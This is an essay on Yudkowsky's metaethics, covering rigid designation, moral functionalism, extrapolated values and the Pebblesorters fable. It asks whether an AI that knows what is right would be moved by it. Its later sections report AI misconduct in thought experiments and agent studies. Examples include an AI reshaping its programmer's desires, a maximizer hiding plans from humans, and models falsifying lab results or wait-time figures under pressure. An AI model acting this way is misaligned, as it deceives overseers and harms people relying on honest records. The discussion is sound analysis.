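We can use the difference between two-place and one-place words to explain whose computation "right" names. A two-place word such as "sexy" has a hidden second input, the admirer. If we fix that input as Fred's tastes today, we get a one-place function that needs only the person admired. If Fred's tastes change tomorrow, the function will still give the same answers, but Fred will no longer agree with it. Yudkowsky thinks "right" is a one-place word of this kind.

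Let *s* be the speaker, *a* an act and *w* the situation she is talking about, which may be imaginary. Let V(*s*, *w*) be what she values in that situation, and let I(*s*, @) be her idealised values, worked out from what she is like in the actual world, @. There are then two ways to understand her when she says that *a* is right in *w*:

1. *a* is right in *w* if and only if V(*s*, *w*) favours *a* in *w*.
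2. *a* is right in *w* if and only if I(*s*, @) favours *a* in *w*.

On the first reading, we use the values the speaker would have in the situation she describes, while on the second we use her actual values for every situation. Yudkowsky tests the two readings by imagining a pill that makes whoever takes it want to kill people.

| Speaker and situation | What the speaker wants in that situation | "Murder is right" on reading 1 | "Murder is right" on reading 2 |
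|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary person, speaking about things as they are | Nobody to be murdered | False | False |
| The same person, speaking about a situation in which she has taken the pill | To kill | True | False |
| Someone who has always had a killer's values, and would keep them after any idealisation, speaking about things as they are | To kill | True | True |

The second row is Yudkowsky's example. Most of us think that a pill could make us want to murder but could not make murder right, and only the second reading fits this view. He writes that if he took the pill, he might well kill people, but something other than morality would be controlling his actions.

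In the third row, the killer's word "right" names a different function, so "Murder is right" is true when he says it. Whether he and the ordinary person then disagree about anything is a further question. The argument also works in reverse, because if he imagines a pill that would make him gentle, he can truly say that murder would still be "right", as he uses the word. The second reading gives each speaker a standard that her own changes of heart cannot alter, but it doesn't give all speakers the same standard.

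The pill is good evidence against the cruder first reading but weaker evidence for the second, because other theories can also explain why we think murder would still be wrong after the pill. A robust realist thinks murder is wrong whatever anybody wants. A non-cognitivist can say that we disapprove now of the murders we imagine, and that calling them wrong is only a way of disapproving of them.

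The case of somebody who has actually swallowed the pill is less clear. If his new values now fix the meaning of his words, he speaks truly when he says that murder is right. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky says that such a person has been harmed and that something other than "should" now directs his actions. That may be so, but Yudkowsky is describing him in our language, which leaves open what the person himself now means by the word.

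One commenter there imagined that the "Dark Lords of the Matrix" had reprogrammed everybody, victims included, to like murder, and asked whether an AI serving human values should follow the old values or the new ones. Another reader wanted the AI to change everyone back and refused to take murder-lovers' moral arguments seriously. The first replied that a time traveller from 1800 could dismiss our arguments against slavery in the same way. Yudkowsky needs some way to count the end of slavery as moral progress and the Dark Lords' reprogramming as damage, and the idealisation in the second reading has to provide it.

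### "If I were fully informed"

*Morality as Fixed Computation* quotes Toby Ord's summary, which equates what I should do with what I would attempt if I were fully informed. Ord took being fully informed to include knowing the best philosophical arguments as well as the relevant facts.

Yudkowsky replied by describing an AI that obeys the principle "Do what I want". It scores the world by how much there is of whatever its programmer wants, and a strong desire counts twice as much as a weak one. If the programmer weakly wants X and has 20 units of it, the score is 20. If he strongly wants Y and has 30 units of it, the score is 60. If X is hard to get and Y is iron atoms, the AI will do best by changing the programmer so that he craves iron atoms and then supplying them in bulk. The AI would score this outcome highly, although the original programmer would have been appalled by it.

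He then compares two calculators. The first is built to calculate 2 + 3 when someone presses "2 + 3", and it can get the sum wrong. The second is built to calculate what it will itself display when someone presses those keys, so whatever it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks that people are like the first calculator, and that somebody whose moral question was "What will I decide to do?" would be like the second.

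This is a little unfair to Ord's summary, which leaves plenty of room for error, since we are never fully informed. But the summary gives the wrong result when applied inside the pill case, because a woman who has taken the pill may still attempt to kill after learning every fact and hearing every argument. It also wrongly implies that a lost person should never ask for directions, because a fully informed person never would. Yudkowsky does not mention this second problem.

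Ord was glad to see the summary rejected, because he thought the position it described was false, but he found the replacement unclear. Yudkowsky now said that "I should X" means that X answers a question beginning "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" Ord asked how anyone could tell what a given person's question was. He imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. No other argument would change her values. Ord asked whether her question is about her own pleasure or everyone's.

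Yudkowsky answered that her question includes both her present concern and her openness to those arguments. Its extrapolated form may well be about everyone's pleasure, and he thought "should" ought to refer to that form. His theory and Ord's summary therefore lead to the same recommendation in Mary's case. They differ on cases like the pill and on what a moral thought is about. Someone pulling a child off the tracks is thinking about the child and need not think about what a better-informed version of herself would do.

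A later reader of the post proposed a repair to the AI's design, which Yudkowsky had said could not be patched. The makers could define human values by what people were like before they switched the AI on, so that it would gain nothing by changing anybody's desires afterwards. This in effect turns the second reading of "right" into an instruction, and it does remove the AI's motive for making the programmer love iron. But it doesn't specify how to get from what people were like to what they would value on reflection.

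### Chappell and rigid designation

Many readers still could not say what the theory was. In 2011, one of them asked for help on LessWrong. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied with a reconstruction of the theory, and the questioner said it finally made sense.

Chappell distinguishes what a word refers to from how it came to refer to it. He uses the idea of rigid designation, in which a name picks out the same thing in every possible situation, however its reference was first settled. For example, "Mark Twain" refers to Samuel Clemens because he took it as his pen name. But we can still use the name to talk about the same man in a possible life where he remained a riverboat pilot and never wrote anything.

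On Chappell's reconstruction, "right" means roughly "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are things outside the speaker, such as children's lives and people's happiness. It means this because the speaker, after some suitable idealisation, desires X, Y and Z. Her desires determine what the word refers to, but she isn't talking about them when she uses it. If she wanted to kill, murder would still be wrong, because we describe that situation using the word's actual meaning.

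Chappell counts three things in the theory's favour. It does not imply that we should give people desires that are easy to satisfy. It fits what we ordinarily say about morality better than a simple theory on which "right" means "what I want". And it posits nothing beyond the natural world, though he would rather advise anyone who insists on that to become an error theorist.

He also suspects that rigid designation is a verbal trick, and he has three further objections. The first is that the theory makes it impossible for people to disagree about fundamental values while meaning the same thing by "right". The second is that it allows a person to know, without investigating, that her own fundamental values are the right ones. The third is that in a properly objective theory, our desires would not even settle what "right" refers to.

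Chappell's second objection is that, on the second reading, a person can be sure her idealised values are right, whatever they turn out to be, because they give her word "right" its meaning. A reader replied that people can be mistaken about what their deepest values are. That is true, and idealisation leaves even more room for error, as Mary shows, but a person who doesn't know what her idealised values are can still be sure that they are right. People sometimes wonder whether they are rotten all the way down. If "rotten" means failing by standards they would keep on reflection, the theory can make sense of this worry only if part of them isn't rotten.

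Yudkowsky rejected the comparison with rigid designation, saying that he cared about what the word refers to and little about the word itself. Someone who thinks of geometry on hearing "numbers" has only attached the word to something else, without saying anything false about numbers. Chappell replied that he had brought in rigid designation just to explain how desires could determine what moral words refer to without being what they refer to. Yudkowsky plainly wants to say that moral words don't refer to desires, and he has no other account of how desires determine what the words do refer to, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about whether to call this rigid designation.

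### Jackson's moral functionalism

In the same 2011 discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that the closest view to his own he had found in academic philosophy was "moral functionalism", also known as analytical descriptivism. Its best-known defender is the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit model this theory of what moral terms mean on an older theory about words for mental states. According to the older theory, "pain" gets its meaning from its role in everyday psychology. Roughly, pain is the state that injuries cause and that makes people wince and want it to stop. Similarly, "right" gets its meaning from its role in folk morality, which is what ordinary people take for granted about right and wrong.

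The method takes a few steps. We first collect what people take for granted: that it is wrong to hurt someone for fun, that a fair division treats like cases alike, that people who think an act right are usually inclined to do it. We join all of this into one very long sentence, T(right, wrong, fair), and then replace the moral words with variables:

There is exactly one trio of properties *x*, *y*, *z* such that T(*x*, *y*, *z*).

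If that is true, "right" names *x*. The sentence now contains no moral words, but it specifies what those words refer to. In the same way, a villager could identify three strangers from a letter saying that A owes money to B, B is married to C, and C spent May abroad, if only one trio in the village fits.

Folk morality is patchy and partly mistaken, so Jackson uses "mature folk morality", which is what folk morality would become after all useful criticism and debate. Jackson and Yudkowsky both think that "right" names a property we could in principle describe without moral words, that the description is too long to give, and that we have to idealise people's current moral beliefs.

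Jackson, though, starts with a theory that a community shares, while Yudkowsky starts with a computation in somebody's brain. If the man who has swallowed the pill is still speaking his neighbours' language, then on Jackson's view his statement "Murder is right" is false, whatever he now wants. Yudkowsky can get this result only by adding that the meaning of a speaker's word depends on something besides the speaker's own brain. He also thought Jackson's version was not quite right for his purposes, because philosophers had not developed ideas such as mature folk morality with Friendly AI in mind.

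Both theories have to deal with an argument that G. E. Moore published in 1903. Somebody who knows that an act makes people happy can still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "good" meant "makes people happy", this would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought the same was true of any other description in natural terms, and concluded that "good" does not mean the same as any of them.

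Yudkowsky answers that "right" and "that big computation" are like two pointers in a computer program, stored addresses that lead to the same place. We can't tell that they do, because we can't write out what is stored there. If we could, asking whether the big computation is right would become asking whether A = A. He thinks we get a hint of this when we ask why happiness is good, which feels more like "Why does 4 = 4?" than "Why does 2 + 2 = 4?" Happiness is already on the list, so there is nothing to work out.

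This is a good reply to the simple form of Moore's argument, which assumes that anyone who understands two expressions can see whether they mean the same thing. The rules of chess settle whether White can always force a win, but a person can know every rule without knowing the answer. Jackson can make the same point about mature folk morality, which nobody could hold in mind all at once.

Moore's question is harder to dismiss when the answer is written out. Suppose a perfectly reliable machine printed a woman's complete, idealised computation, and she read and understood it. Could she still wonder whether it was right? Yudkowsky would say that she can only consult her sense of rightness, which will give the answer yes, and that any remaining doubt is about the printer. That follows if his theory is true, but a critic who thinks she could trust the printer completely and still wonder will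 see that implication as a reason to reject the theory.

### Which arguments count

One LessWrong critic applied Moore's question to the idealisation itself. If we describe the procedure without moral words, we still need to explain why its results are good. If we use moral words, for example by saying that the idealised person hears only the *best* arguments, we rely on the notion we were supposed to explain.

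Yudkowsky faced this problem in his exchange with Ord. He thought learning a new fact was a legitimate way for someone's values to change and being given a drug was not, and he admitted that this was itself a moral judgement. He said that words like "relevant" and "ideal" assume the same distinction. Ord objected that by the "best" arguments he had meant only the most convincing ones. But what convinces people may have little to do with argument, and another reader asked whether hitting someone with an iron rod would count as a convincing argument.

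Yudkowsky uses the person's present values to choose the procedure. We start from her current moral question, which includes her own views on how it ought to change, and extrapolate from there. We can't use her extrapolated values to choose the procedure, because we don't have them until we have used it. If we judged a procedure by the values it produced, almost any procedure could pass, and we would have the same problem as with the second calculator.

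This avoids the circle, but it makes the result depend heavily on the values people start with. Yudkowsky mentions religious fundamentalists who insist that their values must never change. If we defer to their present values, we can't extrapolate at all. He says that responding to facts is always legitimate, but that this is also his own moral judgement. So the procedure for idealising the fundamentalist's values comes partly from Yudkowsky's values.

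Ord also pointed out that a person's values might approve of changing to a second set of values, which might approve of changing to a third, even though the first set would not approve of the third. For example, a strict pacifist might be willing to become someone who would hold an attacker down, and that person might be willing to become someone who would kill to protect a stranger, which would horrify the pacifist. Ord asked whether two good changes had made a bad change. "That's progress," Yudkowsky replied, adding that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our own civilisation. So he requires each step to be legitimate, but gives the earlier self no veto over where the steps lead. The Dark Lords' victims can't appeal to this reasoning, because their reprogramming was not a legitimate step.

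It is not obvious which computation a person starts with. In the post "Abstracted Idealized Dynamics", Yudkowsky considers a calculator that gives 1959 for 19 × 103. The correct answer is 1957, so we say that the calculator has gone wrong, perhaps because a cosmic ray hit it. Physically, it is flawlessly computing something else. We call the result an error because we have a particular model of what the calculator does. A philosopher in the comments asked what plays the role of that model for a human brain, since the physical facts seem to fit many idealisations. Another reader noted that people design calculators to do arithmetic, whereas natural selection "designed" us only to copy our genes, and nobody in the discussion wanted to call copying genes our real morality.

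The philosopher also wondered how anyone could be stubbornly wrong. If a man has contradictory moral beliefs that no argument will change, the contradictions seem to become part of the standard by which we judge him. Yudkowsky can reply that the man's brain may be failing to carry out the computation. But to say so, he needs to know which computation that is, and the man's stubbornness is part of the evidence about it.

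### If the arguments lead to different places

Suppose we have settled what counts as an argument, and a woman is about to hear two. One is that pain is bad no matter who feels it. The other is that we have duties only to those who could have duties to us. If she hears the argument about pain first, she may reject the one about duties because it would leave out babies. If she hears the argument about duties first, she may include babies because they will grow up to have duties, and then decide that the pain of farm animals is sad but no concern of hers. Either way, she has heard the same two arguments, and nobody has misled her about any fact.

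Ten arguments can be heard in 3,628,800 different orders. If the order matters, there may be no single set of values that a person would hold after hearing them all. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different orders might send people toward "distinct attractors". He thought the order of valid arguments wasn't much of a worry when people argue with one another, but a superintelligence could search an enormous number of orders for one that leads to whatever conclusion it wants. He therefore suggested that an AI should follow all the orders and see how far the results agree.

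One way to make this precise is to call an act right if it is right by the values at the end of every order, and wrong if it is wrong by all of them. If every order ends with the woman condemning torture for fun, then torture for fun is wrong. Where the orders disagree, as they might about eating farm animals, it is neither true nor false, in her language, that the act is wrong. We could accept that, since many useful words, such as "bald", have unclear cases as well as clear ones.

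The position is in more trouble if the different orders give results that agree about hardly anything. A LessWrong commenter thought this possibility was enough to refute it. The commenter argued that if a typical person's values become incoherent when we extrapolate them, "right" as Yudkowsky defines it refers to nothing, yet surely the word would still mean something in such a world. Another reader replied that a human mind is a finite computer, so it could work out what it cares about from a complete description of itself. But a finite program can easily give different results when it receives its inputs in a different order. With a complete description, we could predict all the results and still not know which one to use.

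Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this objection by defining the ideal as what he would believe after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". His 2004 proposal for Friendly AI likewise allowed that humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent. These caveats are honest, but they make the truth of "Murder is wrong" depend on a fact about human psychology that nobody has established. The commenter who raised the objection thought that any acceptable theory must do at least as well as using our present preferences. If Yudkowsky used those instead, "right" would name something as long as they were coherent. But Mary's selfishness would then be right by her standard, and an argument that changed her mind would no longer have corrected a mistake.

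Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent critic of Yudkowsky's metaethics, thinks we should take the bad case seriously. In *Morality Isn’t Logical*, his reply to *By Which It May Be Judged*, he argues that we can check a mathematical proof and, if the system is consistent, need not fear that another proof will establish the opposite. In ethics, as in literary criticism, people constantly make arguments that other arguments overturn. For all we know, somebody thinking about fairness is taking a random walk from one conclusion to the next, and would have ended up elsewhere in a different mood.

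A reader responded that moral philosophers may be in the same position as the Pythagoreans before Euclid. The Pythagoreans had no rigorous definition of number and were divided over whether irrational numbers exist, but arithmetic itself was not confused, and later mathematicians resolved the dispute. Dai replied that he was claiming only that we don't yet know how to reason carefully about morality and may never find out, not that it is impossible. He also pointed out that people looking for the correct theory of decision-making can at least expect it to be simple, which helps them recognise it, whereas Yudkowsky thinks human values are complicated.

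Yudkowsky also joined this discussion. He said that he had not given the exact description of morality Dai was asking for, and that his own moral arguments appealed to reasons he hoped other people shared. He claimed only that such a description exists. The Pythagorean comparison supports him insofar as confusion among moral philosophers does not prove that there is nothing to find. But we know that the Pythagoreans were confused about something definite only because somebody later found it.

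In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, Dai lists six possibilities and declines to choose between them. The first two include facts about what everyone should value. In the third there are no such facts, but there is a correct way to turn a jumble of emotions and intuitions into consistent preferences, even if different people get different results. In the fourth there is no correct way, but each person's reflection still settles on one set of preferences. In the fifth, reflection doesn't reliably settle on one set, and the result may depend on whether the person had a cup of coffee before starting. In the sixth there are no facts even about what is rational.

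Dai thought Yudkowsky's position was closest to the third or perhaps the fourth, and a reply apparently written by Yudkowsky accepted this, given Dai's terminology. Dai calls the fifth possibility "moral anti-realist". The fourth and fifth describe the same universe, with the same physics and no values that bind everyone. They differ only in whether people who reflect for long enough settle on stable values. By this classification, Yudkowsky would count as an anti-realist if a cup of coffee could change where his reflection ended up. Even in the fifth case, a paperclip maximizer has what Dai is willing to call real values, because its preferences are already consistent, while humans may have none.

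In late 2025, Dai still thought Yudkowsky had been too confident in his metaethics, and he said so on LessWrong. He thought it was a bad plan for anyone to solve such problems against a deadline and then build the solution into an AI, especially while most professional philosophers still believed the solution was wrong. Someone asked whether academic philosophy was healthy enough for philosophers' opinions to count. Dai's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because the two posts he cited in support rest on how little anyone knows about where moral reflection leads.

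## Knowing what is right without being moved by it

If moral reflection leads to definite conclusions, a mind could work them out and still have no wish to act on them. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a fable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, published twelve days after *The Meaning of Right*. The Pebblesorters are a species whose one passion is making heaps of pebbles. They think the only good reason to eat, mate or work is to build correct heaps and scatter incorrect ones, but they cannot say what makes a heap correct.

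### The heaps of 91 and 1957

At first the Pebblesorters built small heaps, of 23 or 29 pebbles, and could not tell whether larger ones were correct. Then a leader named Biko built a heap of 91 and declared it correct, and his followers built many more like it. Over the next few centuries, educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 was incorrect. They eventually scattered every heap of that size, including Biko's original, which he had made from 91 different gemstones. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. The war ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 pebbles beside a heap of 19, and even the philosopher's own country reluctantly agreed to stop building heaps of 1957.

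A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles. Since 91 is 7 × 13 and 1957 is 19 × 103, both are incorrect. Yudkowsky never mentions primes in the story, and the Pebblesorters have not discovered them. One reader noticed the pattern only when a commenter complained that human morality must be far more complicated than "prime numbers = good". The philosopher uses two heaps to persuade the Pebblesorters without anyone stating the underlying principle, as a well-chosen example can persuade people about a moral question.

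The Pebblesorters are about to build artificial intelligences, and they disagree about whether this is safe. A group of philosophers called the Heap Relativists think that opinions about heaps have changed over the centuries without progressing, and that condemning heaps of 91 is a fashion, as building them once was. They warn that an AI might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. They think it would be no more wrong than the Pebblesorters are, but since Pebblesorters don't want heaps of 8, the Relativists say every computer should have a bomb strapped to it.

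Their warning is sound, because nothing guarantees that an AI will build prime heaps. But they are wrong about 91. It fails the test that the Pebblesorters have always applied without knowing it, and it failed in Biko's day too, even though all his followers admired it.

Yudkowsky can be sure that the Relativists are wrong because he put the primes into the story himself. Wei Dai's suspicion that human moral argument is a random walk is much like the Relativists' view of heaps, and a fable can't refute it. One reader objected that nothing in human morality corresponds to the primes. That may be right, but the fable makes it easier to see how a standard could be definite even though the people who use it can't state it and go to war over it.

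Most Pebblesorters find the Relativists' warning absurd. They say that a mind with a planet-sized brain would surely see that a heap of 8 is incorrect, and that a mind that couldn't see this would be too stupid to be dangerous. The evidence seems to support them, since richer and better-educated civilisations have come to agree about heaps that their ancestors disputed. The Pebblesorters' nearest relatives, the Pebpanzees, build only heaps of 2 and 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9, and fish build no heaps.

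The majority are right that a heap of 8 is incorrect and that a superintelligence would know this. But their best evidence comes from minds that already wanted to build correct heaps, and intelligence helps such minds get what they want. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would want to build them. Cleverer bakers may well bake better bread, but it doesn't follow that a chemist who understands yeast better than any baker will want to bake.

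The majority also think that if Biko had built an AI to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, it would have become intelligent enough to see its mistake and would then have rewritten its goal to favour heaps of 101 or 103. It would have found out that 91 is 7 × 13, but this would not have shown that it had made a mistake, because its goal never mentioned primes. It would have had only its existing goal to use in deciding whether to rewrite that goal. A version of itself that built heaps of 101 would build fewer heaps of 91, so it would have left its goal alone.

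We can do the Pebblesorters' moral philosophy better than they can. If two of their countries were about to fight over heaps of 2021, any of us could stop the war by pointing out that 2021 is 43 × 47, so it isn't prime. Yet knowing this doesn't move us to build prime heaps. One commenter asked the fable's readers whether, now that they could tell that 8 was incorrect, they would devote their lives to prime heaps or go on worrying about human beings. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer could work out which acts we would call right, perhaps including some we haven't made up our minds about, and go on making paperclips.

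Morality is harder to specify than primality, which takes one line to define, because the computation behind "right" is too long for anyone to write out. A machine might therefore never learn human morality in full, but this difficulty gives no reason to think that a machine that did learn it would be motivated to act on it.

### Why humans are usually moved

In comments on LessWrong in 2011, Yudkowsky made the same claim without the fable. He wrote that moral facts are logical facts but do not compel every mind, and that it would be no harder to make a mind that cared whether heaps were prime. His example was a pie that three equally hungry people have worked equally hard to get. It is a fact of arithmetic that giving each person a third divides the pie equally. Humans find this fact compelling when they have to cut the pie, and "fairness" is our name for facts of this sort.

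A paperclip maximizer can also do the arithmetic and work out that humans would call the equal division fair. It will cut the pie into exactly equal pieces if it needs the three people's help, but otherwise it will melt down the knife to make paperclips instead of dividing the pie.

On this account, the facts that move us also determine what our moral words refer to, which explains why we usually want to do what we think is right. Similarly, people usually enjoy their favourite dish because enjoying it is what made it their favourite. They may still get no pleasure from it when they have a cold, and a waiter can know which dish is their favourite and find it disgusting.

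The 2008 position is therefore externalist about minds in general, since a mind can know what is right without being moved by it. Its account of human beings comes closer to internalism, because a person's "right" refers to what she would value on reflection. But even a person's judgment about what is right may fail to motivate her. Suppose a machine that Ord's selfish Mary knows to be reliable tells her that it is right to give away her savings, but doesn't tell her the arguments that would change her values. She may believe the machine, and so judge correctly by the 2008 position's account of "right", yet have no inclination to give any money away.

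### Foot, Brink and Smith

Philosophers had been arguing about people like this for decades. Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which tell you how to get something you want, from categorical imperatives, which apply to you whatever you want. "Take the nine o'clock train" is hypothetical if I say it because you want to be in London by noon, and I will withdraw it if you tell me you don't. "Don't murder" is categorical because it applies to you even if you want to murder someone.

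In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), the British philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out that the rules of etiquette and of clubs also apply to people who don't care about them. A guest who eats peas off his knife breaks a rule of etiquette even if he has no interest in manners, but we don't think the rule automatically gives him a reason to put the knife down. Foot concluded that moral judgements have no better claim than rules of etiquette to be categorical imperatives. An amoral man who agrees that an act is immoral but ignores this is a villain, but Foot did not think he contradicts himself.

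The word "incorrect" works this way for heaps. A pile of 91 stones on a building site is incorrect by the Pebblesorters' standard, whoever put it there, but the builders have no reason to move it. Foot's claim is stronger than externalism. Externalism says only that the amoral man may know what is right without being moved by it, while Foot says he may have no reason to behave better. An externalist can still think that he has a reason and ignores it.

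Foot expected her readers to find this alarming, because it seems to make morality depend on what people happen to care about. She replied that the citizens of besieged Leningrad did not panic at the thought that only their fellow citizens' devotion to the city stood between them and the Germans. People who care about justice could likewise think of themselves as volunteers in its cause. *Volunteers and Conscripts* (2020), a study of her early views, takes its title from this idea, which she eventually abandoned.

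Her reply is reassuring about people, since most of them have some sympathy and sense of fairness, and have lived among others who do. It is much less reassuring about machines. The citizens of Leningrad had good evidence of one another's devotion, but a programmer can't count on a new kind of mind to volunteer to be moral.

David Brink, a moral realist, used a similar character in the 1980s to argue for externalism. His amoralist makes sincere moral judgements, is indifferent to them, and asks, "Why should I be moral?" Brink thought the question was intelligible and that internalists were wrong to rule out such a person by definition. He also explained why such people are rare. If sympathy is deep and widespread among humans, as Hume believed, nearly everyone will want to act morally, at least to some degree, even though moral motivation is "neither necessary, nor universal, nor overriding".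 Yudkowsky gives the same kind of explanation, though he and Brink need not agree about what makes moral judgements true.

Michael Smith defended a more cautious internalism in The Moral Problem (1994). According to his "practicality requirement", someone who judges that it is right to do something is either moved to do it or practically irrational. This allows for a man who knows he ought to phone his sick mother but is too depressed to do it, but it rules out Brink's amoralist, who is supposed to be indifferent yet fully rational.

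Smith also argued that externalists misdescribe good people. Suppose a woman intends to vote for one party, and a friend convinces her that it would be right to vote for the other. If she is a good person, she will now want to vote for the other party. Smith thought an externalist could explain this reliable change only by giving her a general desire to do whatever is right. But then she would care about justice, or about the child on the tracks, only because she wants to do what is right, whereas we expect a good person to care about the child for the child's own sake.

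*Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* replies that an externalist can say the good person both wants to do what is right and cares directly about justice. The 2008 position suggests another reply, because it holds that the arguments that would change a person's mind are already part of her standard. When one of them convinces her, she comes to care about something new, and she doesn't need a further desire in order to act on the conclusion. A mind that didn't respond to arguments in this way could follow every step and conclude only that a human would now change her vote.

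By Smith's requirement, a paperclip maximizer that judges murder to be wrong but isn't moved by that judgment would be practically irrational. Some realists use internalism as a premise in arguing that a superintelligence would be good. But anyone who calls the maximizer irrational faces the Kantian's difficulty again and must find a fault in it without appealing to morality.

### Whether an unmoved mind really judges

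Internalists usually reply that the amoralist is not making moral judgements at all. R. M. Hare said that such a person uses moral words in inverted commas, so that by "Lying is wrong" the amoralist means that other people call lying "wrong". An internalist can likewise say that the paperclip maximizer has only learned how humans use moral words.

*The Externalist and the Amoralist* puts the difficulty for externalists another way. If someone can believe that a thing is good without caring about it at all, it is mysterious how she differs from someone who doesn't believe it.

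It is easy to see how someone could know which of the Pebblesorters' heaps are correct without caring about correctness. Suppose two human traders sell heaps to the Pebblesorters and care only about the gold they get in return. One knows about primes and the other doesn't. The one who knows will never send heaps of 1957 pebbles, because 1957 is not prime, and she will soon be richer than the other. Her belief affects what she does because she wants gold. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer that could tell right from wrong would know which of its plans it had to hide from us.

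Hare's phrase also fits these cases badly because an outsider can know that a word applies before the people she borrowed it from do. One reader imagined the Pebblesorters' AI telling them to build a heap of 108,301, after which their legislatures spend ten years debating whether such a peculiar number can be correct. The number is prime, so the AI was right from the start, when the Pebblesorters had no opinion for it to report.

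An internalist can amend the reply by saying that the AI is judging what the Pebblesorters' standard implies, and that unless it also adopts the standard, it isn't making a judgement of correctness in the full sense. That may be the best way to use the word "judgement", but the maximizer's behaviour would be the same. It would get the same marks in an ethics examination, foresee the same protests and make the same number of paperclips, whether or not we put its moral words in inverted commas. A programmer convinced of internalism would conclude that a machine that sincerely judges murder wrong is to some extent moved to avoid it, but she could find out whether her machine was sincere only by finding out whether it was moved.

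A bolder internalist could claim that nobody can reliably tell which acts are cruel, or which jokes are unkind, without some concern for the people affected. An unmoved mind would then behave differently, because it would misjudge new cases, as a tone-deaf man may learn which recordings critics admire but be unable to judge a new one. This is possible, and the example of primes does not count against it, since one can test for primes without caring about anything. But confidence tricksters are often good judges of other people's feelings. A superintelligence could also build a detailed model of someone who does care and use it to predict her verdicts.

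Someone who sincerely and correctly judges what is right may still have to decide what to do. Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends a realist and externalist view of value. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) questions whether knowing what one ought to do settles what to do. He thinks the only people who avoid the problem are non-cognitivists who treat the two as the same question. The trader who knows that 91 is incorrect must still decide what to do with her 91 pebbles, and learning more about primes won't settle that.

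### An AI told to build correct heaps

One commenter on *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* thought the story supported the opposite conclusion. He argued that a superintelligent AI would easily see that the Pebblesorters were talking about prime numbers, even if they didn't see it themselves. If they had programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would therefore never make heaps of 8, 9 or 1957. He thought that anyone who builds an AI that can communicate with humans will generally give it a similar morality "without even trying".

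Another reader answered that nobody doubts that a superintelligence would know what we want, and that the problem "is that it might not care." This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the commenter who raised it was imagining an AI whose goal is to make correct heaps, and such an AI does care about correctness. The Pebblesorters would still have to work out how to give it that goal when they don't know what correctness is.

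Suppose the Pebblesorters show an early, rather stupid version of the AI every heap up to 100 and tell it which are correct. It adopts the goal of building heaps whose size is not divisible by any number from 2 to 10 except itself. This rule matches primality for every heap from 2 to 120 and first fails at 121, which is 11 × 11. The Pebblesorters test the AI on small heaps, find no errors, and let it improve itself. The AI comes to understand primes, and it knows that its makers wanted prime heaps and would be horrified by a heap of 121. But its goal is still the rule it adopted when it was stupid, and a heap of 121 satisfies that rule.

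Rob Bensinger made the general point in a 2013 LessWrong post, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". A finished superintelligence could tell its makers exactly what they had meant by their instructions, but they have to write the goals of the first version, which Bensinger calls the seed, before the superintelligence exists. Telling the seed to replace its values with better ones once it is clever enough to understand what "Friendly" means would not by itself avoid the problem, he argues. The makers would have to code that instruction too, including some way for the seed to recognise Friendliness. If they got this slightly wrong, the AI would rewrite itself to fit the wrong description.

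Bensinger was answering Richard Loosemore, who had ridiculed the idea that an AI told to maximise human pleasure would put everybody on a dopamine drip. Loosemore thought that an AI so confused about what people meant could never have become powerful. But the AI need not be confused. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a commenter explains that Yudkowsky expects such an AI to understand its makers' protests perfectly, know that they now regard the goal as a mistake, and carry on because nobody programmed it to want what they want.

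Bensinger's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine that understands an instruction will follow it as its makers intended, but it is less good as a prediction. A later critic on LessWrong objected that it assumes programmers write the AI's goal by hand, which is not how people make language models, and that "doesn't care" should have been "might not care". A language model learns what people mean by "wrong" from a vast amount of human writing before its developers train it to behave in any particular way, so they can use the word in its training without defining it. They still have to get the model to act on what it knows, and experiments can test how far they have succeeded.

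*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models in simulated jobs where breaking the rules would help them meet a target. In one of the 40 scenarios, the model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 were eligible. MiniMax-M2.7 made up the shortfall by overwriting the laboratory results of the other 25. A panel of models judged the runs and found deliberate violations at rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The researchers then asked each model, in a separate query, to judge its own conduct. The models that had committed violations judged between 60.9% and 95.7% of them unethical, and 247 of 298 overall. But they made these judgments afterwards, with the whole record available, so we can't tell whether they had thought the acts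 wrong at the time. The scenarios are artificial, and no human checked the panel's scores.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) put 248 scenarios to OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and asked for its moral judgement without showing it what it had done. In one scenario, Dana, a hospital administrator, has to report an average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, and will probably keep her job if she reports less than 30. Asked about Dana, the model consistently said that she should enter the true figure, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Among scenarios selected because the model sometimes misbehaved in them, it usually acted against its own judgement in 19%, compared with 10% in versions without the pressure. This difference is at the edge of what the experiment could detect, though a finer measure,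 based on the probabilities the model gave to each option, showed a small but clearer effect.

These models are not much like Brink's amoralist, who would be indifferent to his moral judgements with or without pressure. OLMo usually did what it had judged right, and did so more often without pressure. Smith could describe it as practically irrational, and Hare could say that it was only repeating what people call "wrong". The stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view is that the gap between judgement and action depended on how developers had trained the model. Reblitz-Richardson also compared two models that Meta and the research institute Ai2 had made by further training the same underlying network in different ways. Meta's version acted against its own judgement more often under pressure, but Ai2's showed no detectable gap of this kind.

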